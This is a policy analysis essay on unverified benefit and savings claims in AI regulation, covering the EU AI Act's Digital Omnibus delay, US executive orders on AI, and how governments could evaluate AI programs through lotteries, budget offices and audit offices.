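The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing or built into cars and toys, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to delay and loosen them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote for an amended version on 16 June. The amended version entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and those built into products have until August 2028.

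The headline claim in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) was that the package could save businesses "up to" €5 billion by 2029. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published the same day, put the total at "at least" €5 billion. The announcement added €150 billion a year from digital "wallets" that companies could use to sign documents and deal with authorities. The Commission explained separately that this figure assumes every company adopts a wallet, and it is unrelated to AI safety rules.

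The changes to the AI Act account for €297 million to €433 million a year, or less than €1 per EU resident. The final law did not adopt all of them, as A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows:

| Proposed change | Claimed saving per year | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI | €222.75 million | Softer duty kept |
| Delay the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | Adopted, with fixed dates |
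| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | Adopted, with exceptions |
| Simplify paperwork for mid-sized firms | €2.5 million | Adopted |
| End registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | €148,500 | Rejected, but registration simplified |

The Commission calculated the largest saving by assuming that the training duty costs each of 222,750 companies €1,000 a year, on top of training they would provide anyway. In its survey of companies, 36 percent of respondents expected a cost of between zero and €10,000. The Commission argued that the average would be much lower because large firms were overrepresented, but it did not explain why it chose €1,000. At €200 per company, the saving would be €45 million.

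The saving from the delay comes from a second survey question. Companies need technical standards that spell out how to comply, and these were late. The Commission estimated that complying without them would cost 34 percent more:

0.34 × (€100 million to €500 million for compliance + €100 million for verification) = €68 million to €204 million

In the survey, 20 percent of respondents expected costs to rise by over 80 percent, 13 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. The average is 34 percent only if one counts that group as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a figure, the average is about 57 percent, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. However, the Commission lists the saving as recurring every year, although it should end once the delayed rules apply.

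The estimate for mid-sized firms contains a plain error. The Commission assumes that there are 38,000 such firms, that 41 percent use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the rules affect 10 percent of the developers:

38,000 × 0.41 ÷ 3 × 0.10 ≈ 520 firms

The document gives 1,250, apparently because someone left out the 41 percent. The error amounts to only about €1.5 million a year, but a careful reviewer would have caught it.

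### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, and an independent board reviews it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission did not prepare a separate assessment for the AI changes because it considered them "technical in nature". The Commission's own guidance requires an assessment when it expects a major impact or can choose between alternative policies. It had at least one such choice, over the start date. The Commission wanted the date to depend on when standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, which a technology industry association had wanted.

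The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted little besides savings. For example, ending registration would have saved €100 per company but could have made enforcement harder and left the public less informed about which systems were in use. Companies that had already prepared for August 2026 may also have wasted money.

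The Commission acknowledged that a delay could postpone the protection of fundamental rights. It called this proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be impractical or extremely expensive. That argument is reasonable, but the Commission never estimated how much harm the rules would have prevented during the delay, so nobody can compare the savings with the protection people gave up.

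The Commission had repeatedly skipped these steps. The European Ombudsman's June 2026 *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission had called all of them urgent and omitted impact assessments. In one case, it gave its departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment. The decision does not cover the AI proposal, for which the Commission gave a reason other than urgency.

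### Did the savings figure matter?

Unverified benefit claims have probably not changed decisions about AI safety rules much. The Commission set out its plan to reduce regulatory burdens in February 2025, nine months before it published the AI calculation. The calculated savings count towards a target of €37.5 billion a year. Vauchez (2026) argues in *Omnibus to Nowhere* that this target rests on no demonstrated link between deregulation and growth. The calculation therefore measured progress towards a goal the Commission already had.

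Lawmakers did not favor the changes with the largest claimed savings either. They restored a version of the training duty, although removing it accounted for at least half of the claimed saving, and accepted the delay, which accounted for less. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, cited legal certainty and competitiveness when it announced the final adoption, but gave no savings figure.

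The projected €5 billion in savings reached the public debate. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German AI Association argues that the figure shows "the scale of the challenge" facing European companies. This treats an estimate of what a proposal might save as proof of how heavy the burden was.

The late standards are the best explanation for the delay. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that national governments said late standards and unfinished national enforcement arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. The late standards also explain why lawmakers accepted the delay but did not agree to end registration, which did not depend on standards.

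Lobbying may have contributed. The Jacques Delors Centre cites a campaign group's study that found close similarities between the proposals and large technology companies' positions. It also reports that Meta's representatives met members of three right-wing groups in the European Parliament 38 times, and points to American threats of retaliation against European digital rules. *By Invitation Only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) describes narrow, closed-door consultations dominated by large companies, but these were about the sustainability package, not the AI rules. The final dates for the AI rules match those the technology association requested, but they were also the latest dates in the Commission's original proposal, so the match does not show that the association influenced them.

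Some critics object to the rules themselves. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

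### Executive orders in the United States

Days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It directed agencies to review, and where necessary undo, what they had done under President Biden's AI order, which Trump had already revoked. The new order set a goal of "global AI dominance" but included no estimate of what Biden's policies had cost or what removing them would gain. Republicans had already promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, so no later figure could have caused the decision to repeal it.

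The second order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. It credits the administration's earlier efforts with "trillions of dollars of investments" but names no source. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, so a total in the trillions presumably includes pledges for later years. The figure also doesn't subtract investment that would have happened anyway, and companies were already investing heavily in AI before Trump took office.

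According to the order, the United States is in a race with its adversaries, and 50 different sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls the state rules "inconsistent and costly". Someone who believes that falling behind China would be a disaster has a reason to oppose these laws regardless of the investment total. That belief also needs evidence, particularly evidence that state safety laws slow American companies enough to change which country leads.

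These arguments have not persuaded everyone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite the December order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Bills in London and Washington

In July 2024 the new British government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. The bill still had not appeared six months later, when the government published the AI plan with the £400 billion figure from Google's consultants. The Guardian reported two reasons for the delay that don't depend on that figure. In February 2025 it reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright.

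Congress has not yet made a decision that unverified benefit claims could explain. As of 4 December 2026, it had three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and none was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the news site Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

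These proposals would put very different amounts of benefit at risk. If approval takes a month, people would lose roughly a month of a new model's benefits under the MONITOR Act. They could lose far more under a limit on capabilities, though it might also prevent far more harm.

### How officials respond to evidence

Experiments can also test whether figures matter. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville surveyed policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated a development program's effect, saw the results of an evaluation, and estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

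Mixed evidence can make officials more optimistic if they respond more strongly to favorable results than to unfavorable ones. Suppose officials expect a subsidy to raise AI adoption by 4 percentage points. Half of them see a study that found an 8-point increase and move 60 percent of the way towards it, to 6.4. The other half see an equally good study that found no effect and move only 30 percent of the way, to 2.8. The officials' average estimate rises to 4.6 points, even though the average of the two studies equals their original estimate of 4.

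Beliefs can affect decisions, though they do not always. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs based on the findings. In the second, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely than others to send such letters.

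Good evidence often goes unused even when the change it supports is cheap and nobody lobbies against it, as with a reminder letter. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities and found that the cities adopted the tested change in only 27 percent of cases. The strength of the evidence did little to predict adoption. Whether the city was already sending the letter or message that the trial modified was a much better predictor.

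These experiments make it plausible that a large, optimistic figure without a margin of error would influence officials, especially those with no strong view. They also suggest that such a figure would have less influence where parties and companies have already taken sides. None of the experiments tested an unverified forecast or a decision about safety rules.

### The charge of a double standard

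Critics argue that regulators must prove harm while promoters of AI don't have to prove benefit. The EU case supports them. The Commission published an impact assessment covering compliance costs, safety and fundamental rights when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, but published mainly a list of savings when it proposed to delay the Act. Public spending often faces a lower standard of proof too. Canada funded its superclusters based on a projection of 50,000 jobs that the Parliamentary Budget Officer could not reproduce.

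Part of the difference is defensible. A rule forces people to do something, so it seems fair to ask the government for reasons first. A company that overestimates the value of its product loses its own money, and customers who find the product useless can stop paying, so nobody needs to verify that benefit in advance.

This defence does not cover taxpayers who fund an AI program or bystanders injured by an unsafe system, because they never agreed to the risk. It would be more consistent to ask for evidence from anyone who imposes a cost or risk on others. Regulators would have to justify compliance costs, ministers would have to justify subsidies, and developers would have to show that their systems do not endanger outsiders.

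In a 1983 case about car safety, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a federal agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, just as it must for adopting one. The ruling does not bind Congress when it passes a law.

Requiring proof of benefit can also keep useful products off the market. Since 1962, US drug companies have had to show that a new drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and left patients worse off overall. Later researchers attributed some of the decline to other causes, but a similar requirement for every AI product would delay some useful ones.

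### Unverified claims for and against rules

Supporters of safety rules also make claims that nobody has checked. For example, lawmakers added the AI Act's training duty during the original negotiations, so the Commission's impact assessment did not cover it. When the Commission later wanted to remove the duty, neither side had measured what it cost or whether it made anyone use AI more safely.

Estimates of the whole Act's cost vary widely. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation has received money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had helped prepare the Commission's own cost study, disputed this in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI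 Act* (2021). They objected that the think tank had applied a 17 percent cost increase to all AI spending, although most of the requirements cover only high-risk systems. The 17 percent figure also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the Act's requirements.

The Commission's middle assumption is that 10 percent of AI spending is on high-risk systems, which would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion. Its original estimate of €200 million to €600 million a year, including verification, comes to €1 billion to €3 billion over five years. That may be too low, because the Commission has since accepted that some costs could be higher than it first thought. The 42-country study found that AI guidance and regulation coincided with lower patenting, but it does not show that the rules were the cause.

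Past regulations suggest which way such forecasts tend to err. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), compared predicted and actual costs for more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators overestimated the total cost more often than they underestimated it. But for ordinary rules, they underestimated the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed about as often as they overestimated it. Total costs were often lower than predicted because the rules achieved less than predicted. If 600 factories install a filter instead of the expected 1,000, the cost is 40 percent below the forecast, and the benefit probably is too.

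*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a review of 47 federal rules by the US Office of Management and Budget, found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, but overestimated benefits more often.

Digital rules can also do more harm than regulators expect. In 2012 the Commission predicted that its new data protection law, the GDPR, would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year by replacing different national rules with a single one. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have been worthless or may have misused people's data, so the loss to users may be smaller than the count suggests, but the Commission's forecast left it out.

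There is even less evidence on how much harm AI safety rules prevent. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, when the high-risk rules for products will have applied for less than a year and a half.

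## How could governments check the benefits of AI programs?

A ministry can check a program most cheaply if it plans the check before awarding any money, while it can still draw lots among applicants and ask all of them for access to their records. The British science department promised this kind of early planning in its first evaluation strategy (DSIT, 2025), where it expects evaluation to take up about 1 to 10 percent of a program's budget. The strategy describes three obstacles: comparable unfunded projects are hard to find because science funding goes to the most promising proposals, benefits can take decades to appear, and they spread through the economy by indirect routes.

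### A grant with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a ministry has £10 million to help small firms adopt AI. It can afford 400 grants of £25,000, and 1,000 firms apply.

Before it invites applications, the ministry should state an outcome and a date. For example, it could promise that in the third year after the award, the average recipient will have £20,000 more value added than it would have had without the grant. It should also publish the assumptions behind that figure. Say the average applicant has value added of £1 million a year, AI raises this by 4 percent, and half of the recipients would not have adopted AI by then without help:

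0.5 × 0.04 × £1,000,000 = £20,000

On the application form, every firm agrees to let researchers link its tax, payroll and business-register records, whether or not it gets a grant. Reviewers then score all 1,000 applications, and the ministry keeps every score. Ministers may not want to leave the best proposals to chance, so the ministry could use a lottery only for the middle group:

| Applicants by score | Number | Grants |
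|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 100, without a lottery |
| Middle | 600 | 300, by lottery |
| Lowest | 300 | None |

This compromise makes the study less precise. If the standard deviation of changes in value added is £60,000, the smallest average effect the study could reliably detect is about £11,900 with a lottery for all 400 grants among the best 800 applicants, and about £13,700 with 300 winners and 300 losers. The saved scores partly make up for this by allowing a second test. Applicants just above the lower cutoff had a 50 percent chance of a grant, while those just below it had none. Dividing any jump in outcomes at the cutoff by 0.5 gives another estimate of the grant's effect.

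The ministry should appoint an independent evaluator before the draw, and the evaluator should publish its analysis plan before it sees any results. DSIT requires an evaluation steering group, which brings in outside criticism, only for programs of over £40 million, so the ministry in this example would have to set one up voluntarily. It should also wait until the third year is over before offering grants to the lottery's losers, because an earlier offer would end the comparison.

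With linked records, the evaluator can measure value added without surveying firms. It should count closed firms as producing nothing, since leaving them out would hide failures. Tax records do not show whether a firm uses AI, so the evaluator still needs a short questionnaire for that. A small payment would encourage unsuccessful applicants to answer it.

Suppose that after three years 90 percent of the winners use AI, but so do 60 percent of the losers:

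| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in AI use between winners and losers | 50 points | 30 points |
| Yearly gain per additional user | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Average yearly gain per grant | £20,000 | £12,000 |

AI was as useful as the ministry expected, but more firms than expected adopted it without a grant. The average gain of £12,000 has a margin of error of about £9,600 either way, so the true figure could be £20,000. The estimate of the gap in AI use is much more precise, at about 23 to 37 percentage points. The ministry can therefore be confident that it underestimated deadweight, and it can see this only because it published that assumption separately. If firms that won grants took customers from firms that missed out, the £12,000 would be too high. The ministry could check for this by varying the share of winners from region to region.

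Finally, the ministry should announce in advance how the results will affect renewal. If the grant pays for itself at £10,000 a year, the ministry could commit to renewing it when the estimate is above that level, redesigning it when the estimate is below, and closing it when the whole range is below. It should not close a program merely because a result is not statistically significant. In this example the grant continues, but the next round should favour firms that are unlikely to adopt AI on their own.

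### Programs that a government cannot randomise

A national computing centre has to ration its computing time, and it can do that partly by lottery. If 300 research teams qualify and there is room for 150, comparing the teams that win time with those that don't shows what the time added to their work. A government can't assign the centres themselves by lottery, because a country usually builds only one.

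That comparison does not show whether the government should have built the centre, because the teams might have rented the same computing elsewhere. Comparing the centre's cost with rental prices can help answer that question. If the centre costs £100 million a year and supplies 40 million chip-hours, each hour costs £2.50. If a cloud provider would charge £2, the centre costs £20 million a year more than renting. The ministry then has to name a benefit worth that much, such as keeping medical data in the country.

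The best way to evaluate a single data-centre zone is probably to compare it with shortlisted sites that lost. The ministry should keep their applications and track investment, jobs and grid connections at every site. If a losing site gets a similar data centre anyway, the winning site might have got one without help too. Chance could explain most differences between one zone and a few losing sites, so the evaluator also needs evidence of why each company chose its site, such as board papers and earlier planning applications.

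DSIT has tried two other approaches to small or unusual programs. For grants to space companies, its data scientists are linking many administrative records to build a comparison group, although there are few recipients. For some international research funds, evaluators describe what counts as good or poor value, then judge all the evidence against those descriptions. If they write the descriptions before they see the results, nobody can change the standard afterwards to suit them. But this method cannot measure how much would have happened without the money.

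### Who should do the checking?

Budget offices can work quickly and do not answer to the ministry that made the promise. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer showed with a single calculation that the superclusters' GDP projection was implausible, but could not test what the program had achieved.

The Dutch planning bureau, the CPB, checks claims before the government commits money. In 2021 the economics ministry and a coalition of AI organisations asked the National Growth Fund, a public investment fund, for €1.05 billion for a program called AiNed. They put AI's potential at 1.6 percent of Dutch GDP, or €14.5 billion, citing mainly a study by the consultancy McKinsey. CPB (2021) objected that this was the potential of AI as a whole, of which AiNed would affect only a part, and that it was unclear which developments would happen without the program. The total also included effects on wellbeing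 and unemployment that do not directly change GDP, and had no margin of error. The CPB called the claimed effects overstated and very uncertain.

The CPB also asked why the public should pay for each of the program's twelve parts. It supported grants for young scientists, European research networks, and laboratories that study ethical, legal and social questions, because private funders would earn little from them. Those parts accounted for about €90 million of the €345 million requested for the first phase. The CPB saw no clear case for subsidising retraining, since firms that need skilled workers benefit directly from training them. It could not judge most of the projects with companies, because the organisers had not settled how to select them. The organisers had also based the total budget on what leading countries spend, rather than adding up the cost of each activity.

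The fund's advisory committee considered the CPB's analysis but did not have to follow it. According to the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds (2022), AiNed got €44 million in the first round and another €44 million with conditions, partly for the laboratories that the CPB had supported. The award resembles the CPB's advice, but this does not prove that the advice was decisive. The committee could also draw on other assessments, such as *Analyse additionaliteitsrisico Nationaal Groeifonds aanvragen* (2021), in which Invest-NL, a public investment company, examined the risk that the fund would pay for things that would happen anyway.

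AiNed's plan had three phases, and the second could start only if the first passed a review 20 months after the program began. A review at that point is early enough to stop a badly run program but too early to measure effects on productivity. It should therefore use early results, such as the difference in AI use between applicants that won funding and those that did not.

Audit offices usually review programs after the government has spent the money, but they can demand documents that outsiders never see. France's Cour des comptes found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the government had launched the second phase of its AI strategy without first evaluating the program. Officials had great difficulty working out what the first phase had cost, which the auditors put at just under €1.3 billion, and nobody could give a reliable figure for the private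 money that had contributed to it. Politicians can also use audit findings to question the government. Valentin's written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, compared the findings with its announcements of €109 billion for AI.

The French auditors were less strict about benefits. They list a doubling of French AI start-ups since 2021, to more than 1,000, and a rise from 13th to fifth place in the Global AI Index among the strategy's early results, but do not estimate how many start-ups there would have been without the strategy. A ranking is an even weaker measure of whether a program worked, because a country can fall while its AI sector improves. Israel's State Comptroller criticised the national AI program partly because Israel had dropped from fifth to ninth in the same index. CTech's *Comptroller flags gaps in Israel's national AI program*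 reports that the body behind the program replied that Israel was still in the top ten.

Other audits have focused on management. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *Management of artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2025) reports that 15.3 percent of public bodies use AI, and that €42.35 million of projects to develop language resources for AI have been delayed. Britain's National Audit Office is at an earlier stage. According to *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), it plans a few case studies for 2026–27 and expects checks on AI to become a routine part of audits between 2030 and 2035.

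Central evaluation units can influence a program's design while a lottery is still possible. Britain's Evaluation Task Force worked with DSIT on guidance for evaluating AI projects, and DSIT has promised to enter all its evaluations in a government registry. DSIT also commissioned an evaluation of the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, with findings due by early 2026. But a unit inside government may find it hard to criticise a program that ministers like.

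A planning bureau or budget office could test the forecast, a central unit could approve the design before the first award, and auditors could check whether the ministry followed it.

### What twelve audit offices found

For the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), 12 members of EUROSAI, a European association of national audit offices, worked through more than 92 shared questions on how prepared their governments were for AI. Israel led the audit, and the other participants were Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

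Seven of the nine governments that answered a question about productivity (78 percent) reported that AI had raised it. Only 44 percent of governments, apparently four of nine, had any mechanism for assessing whether their AI projects worked. If the same nine answered both questions, at least three reported gains without a way to assess them.

The auditors did not compare offices that used AI with offices that did not. They asked by what percentage productivity had risen, but their results chapter gives no percentage. It does report one case in which AI saved €20.4 million in 2022 and was expected to save €60 million in 2024, but it does not explain how these figures were calculated. Only 45 percent of governments had a defined AI budget, so many would have struggled to compare benefits with costs.

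Estonia's auditors found that the organisations they surveyed had created about 30 AI tools. Most were still in testing and did not yet offer significant savings, better services or faster decisions.

### From a checked figure to a safety rule

An evaluation of a grant can also improve the impact assessment of a safety rule, as long as officials take the right number from it. Suppose a rule would delay some AI products by three months while companies test them. Next year 10,000 small firms plan to adopt AI, and a fifth of them would buy products that the rule covers. In the grant example, AI was worth £40,000 a year to each additional user, so the forgone benefit is

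10,000 × 0.2 × £40,000 × 0.25 = £20 million

The £12,000 average gain per grant measures what the subsidy added, not what AI is worth to a firm that uses it, so it does not belong in this calculation. The calculation also has to include the margin of error. If the gain per user is between £8,000 and £72,000, the forgone benefit is between £4 million and £36 million. Firms that adopt AI without a subsidy may gain more than those that needed one, so the assessment should also include a higher estimate.

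A central evaluation unit could keep such figures in a public register that lists each figure's range, date and expiry date, and the AI tools that firms used. A regulator would have to use the current figure or explain why it did not. The unit would update the gain per user whenever a new evaluation finished, and at least once a year. The regulator would update the delay by recording how long tests take once the rule is in force. An outside reviewer should check both, because the regulator has reason to understate the delay and a ministry that promotes AI has reason to overstate the gain.

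Estimates of harm should go into the same register. The evaluation of the AI Safety Institute could contribute, but DSIT asked for it to focus on how well the institute had developed and on its early influence, neither of which measures how much harm the institute's work prevents.

### Objections to evaluation

The ministry in the grant example could measure the gap in AI use after one year and hold a new lottery every six months, so that each round tests current products. This would help address the most common complaint, that AI changes every month while an evaluation takes years. A three-year study does describe old tools by the time it ends. But AI programs are often slow too. France announced the second phase of its strategy in November 2021 and had used only 35 percent of the money by June 2025, which left plenty of time to collect data on a comparison group. The French government also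 had to redirect money to generative AI, which it had not anticipated. A ministry should be free to change its goals like this, provided it keeps the original ones on record.

Supporters of research funding argue that a few large successes can pay for many failures, so averages are not very informative. An evaluator can instead examine the successes individually. Suppose one company in a £10 million program creates £50 million of value. That company alone justifies the program if the grant raised its chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. Investors' records from before the award can help show whether an increase that large is plausible. The evaluator should also look for large successes among rejected applicants. The French auditors count 16 start-ups worth over $1 billion that use AI in their products, but without a comparison with rejected applicants, nobody can tell how many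 owe their success to public money.

Some programs have strategic aims, such as reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. The CPB accepted that a country may need its own AI for national security or to protect democratic freedoms, but it did not accept dependence alone as a sufficient reason. It wanted AiNed's organisers to explain why buying foreign products was not an option, and it noted that their selection criteria did not mention national security. A ministry can make a strategic aim testable by stating what the country should be able to do, such as keeping hospitals' AI systems running for three months after a foreign supplier withdraws. The ministry can then run a drill and publish how much this ability costs compared with buying the service abroad.

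Evaluators may also become too close to the people they evaluate. A consultancy that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and an audit office can start to favour particular policies. The National Audit Office plans to engage the government on investing in AI, which could make it harder to criticise those investments later. But an evaluator can be critical without being organisationally separate. The CPB formally belongs to the ministry that submitted AiNed, yet it published a critical assessment. The evaluator's contract should guarantee the right to publish, and a body other than the one being evaluated should pay for the work. Approved researchers should also have access to the linked records so that a second team can repeat the analysis.
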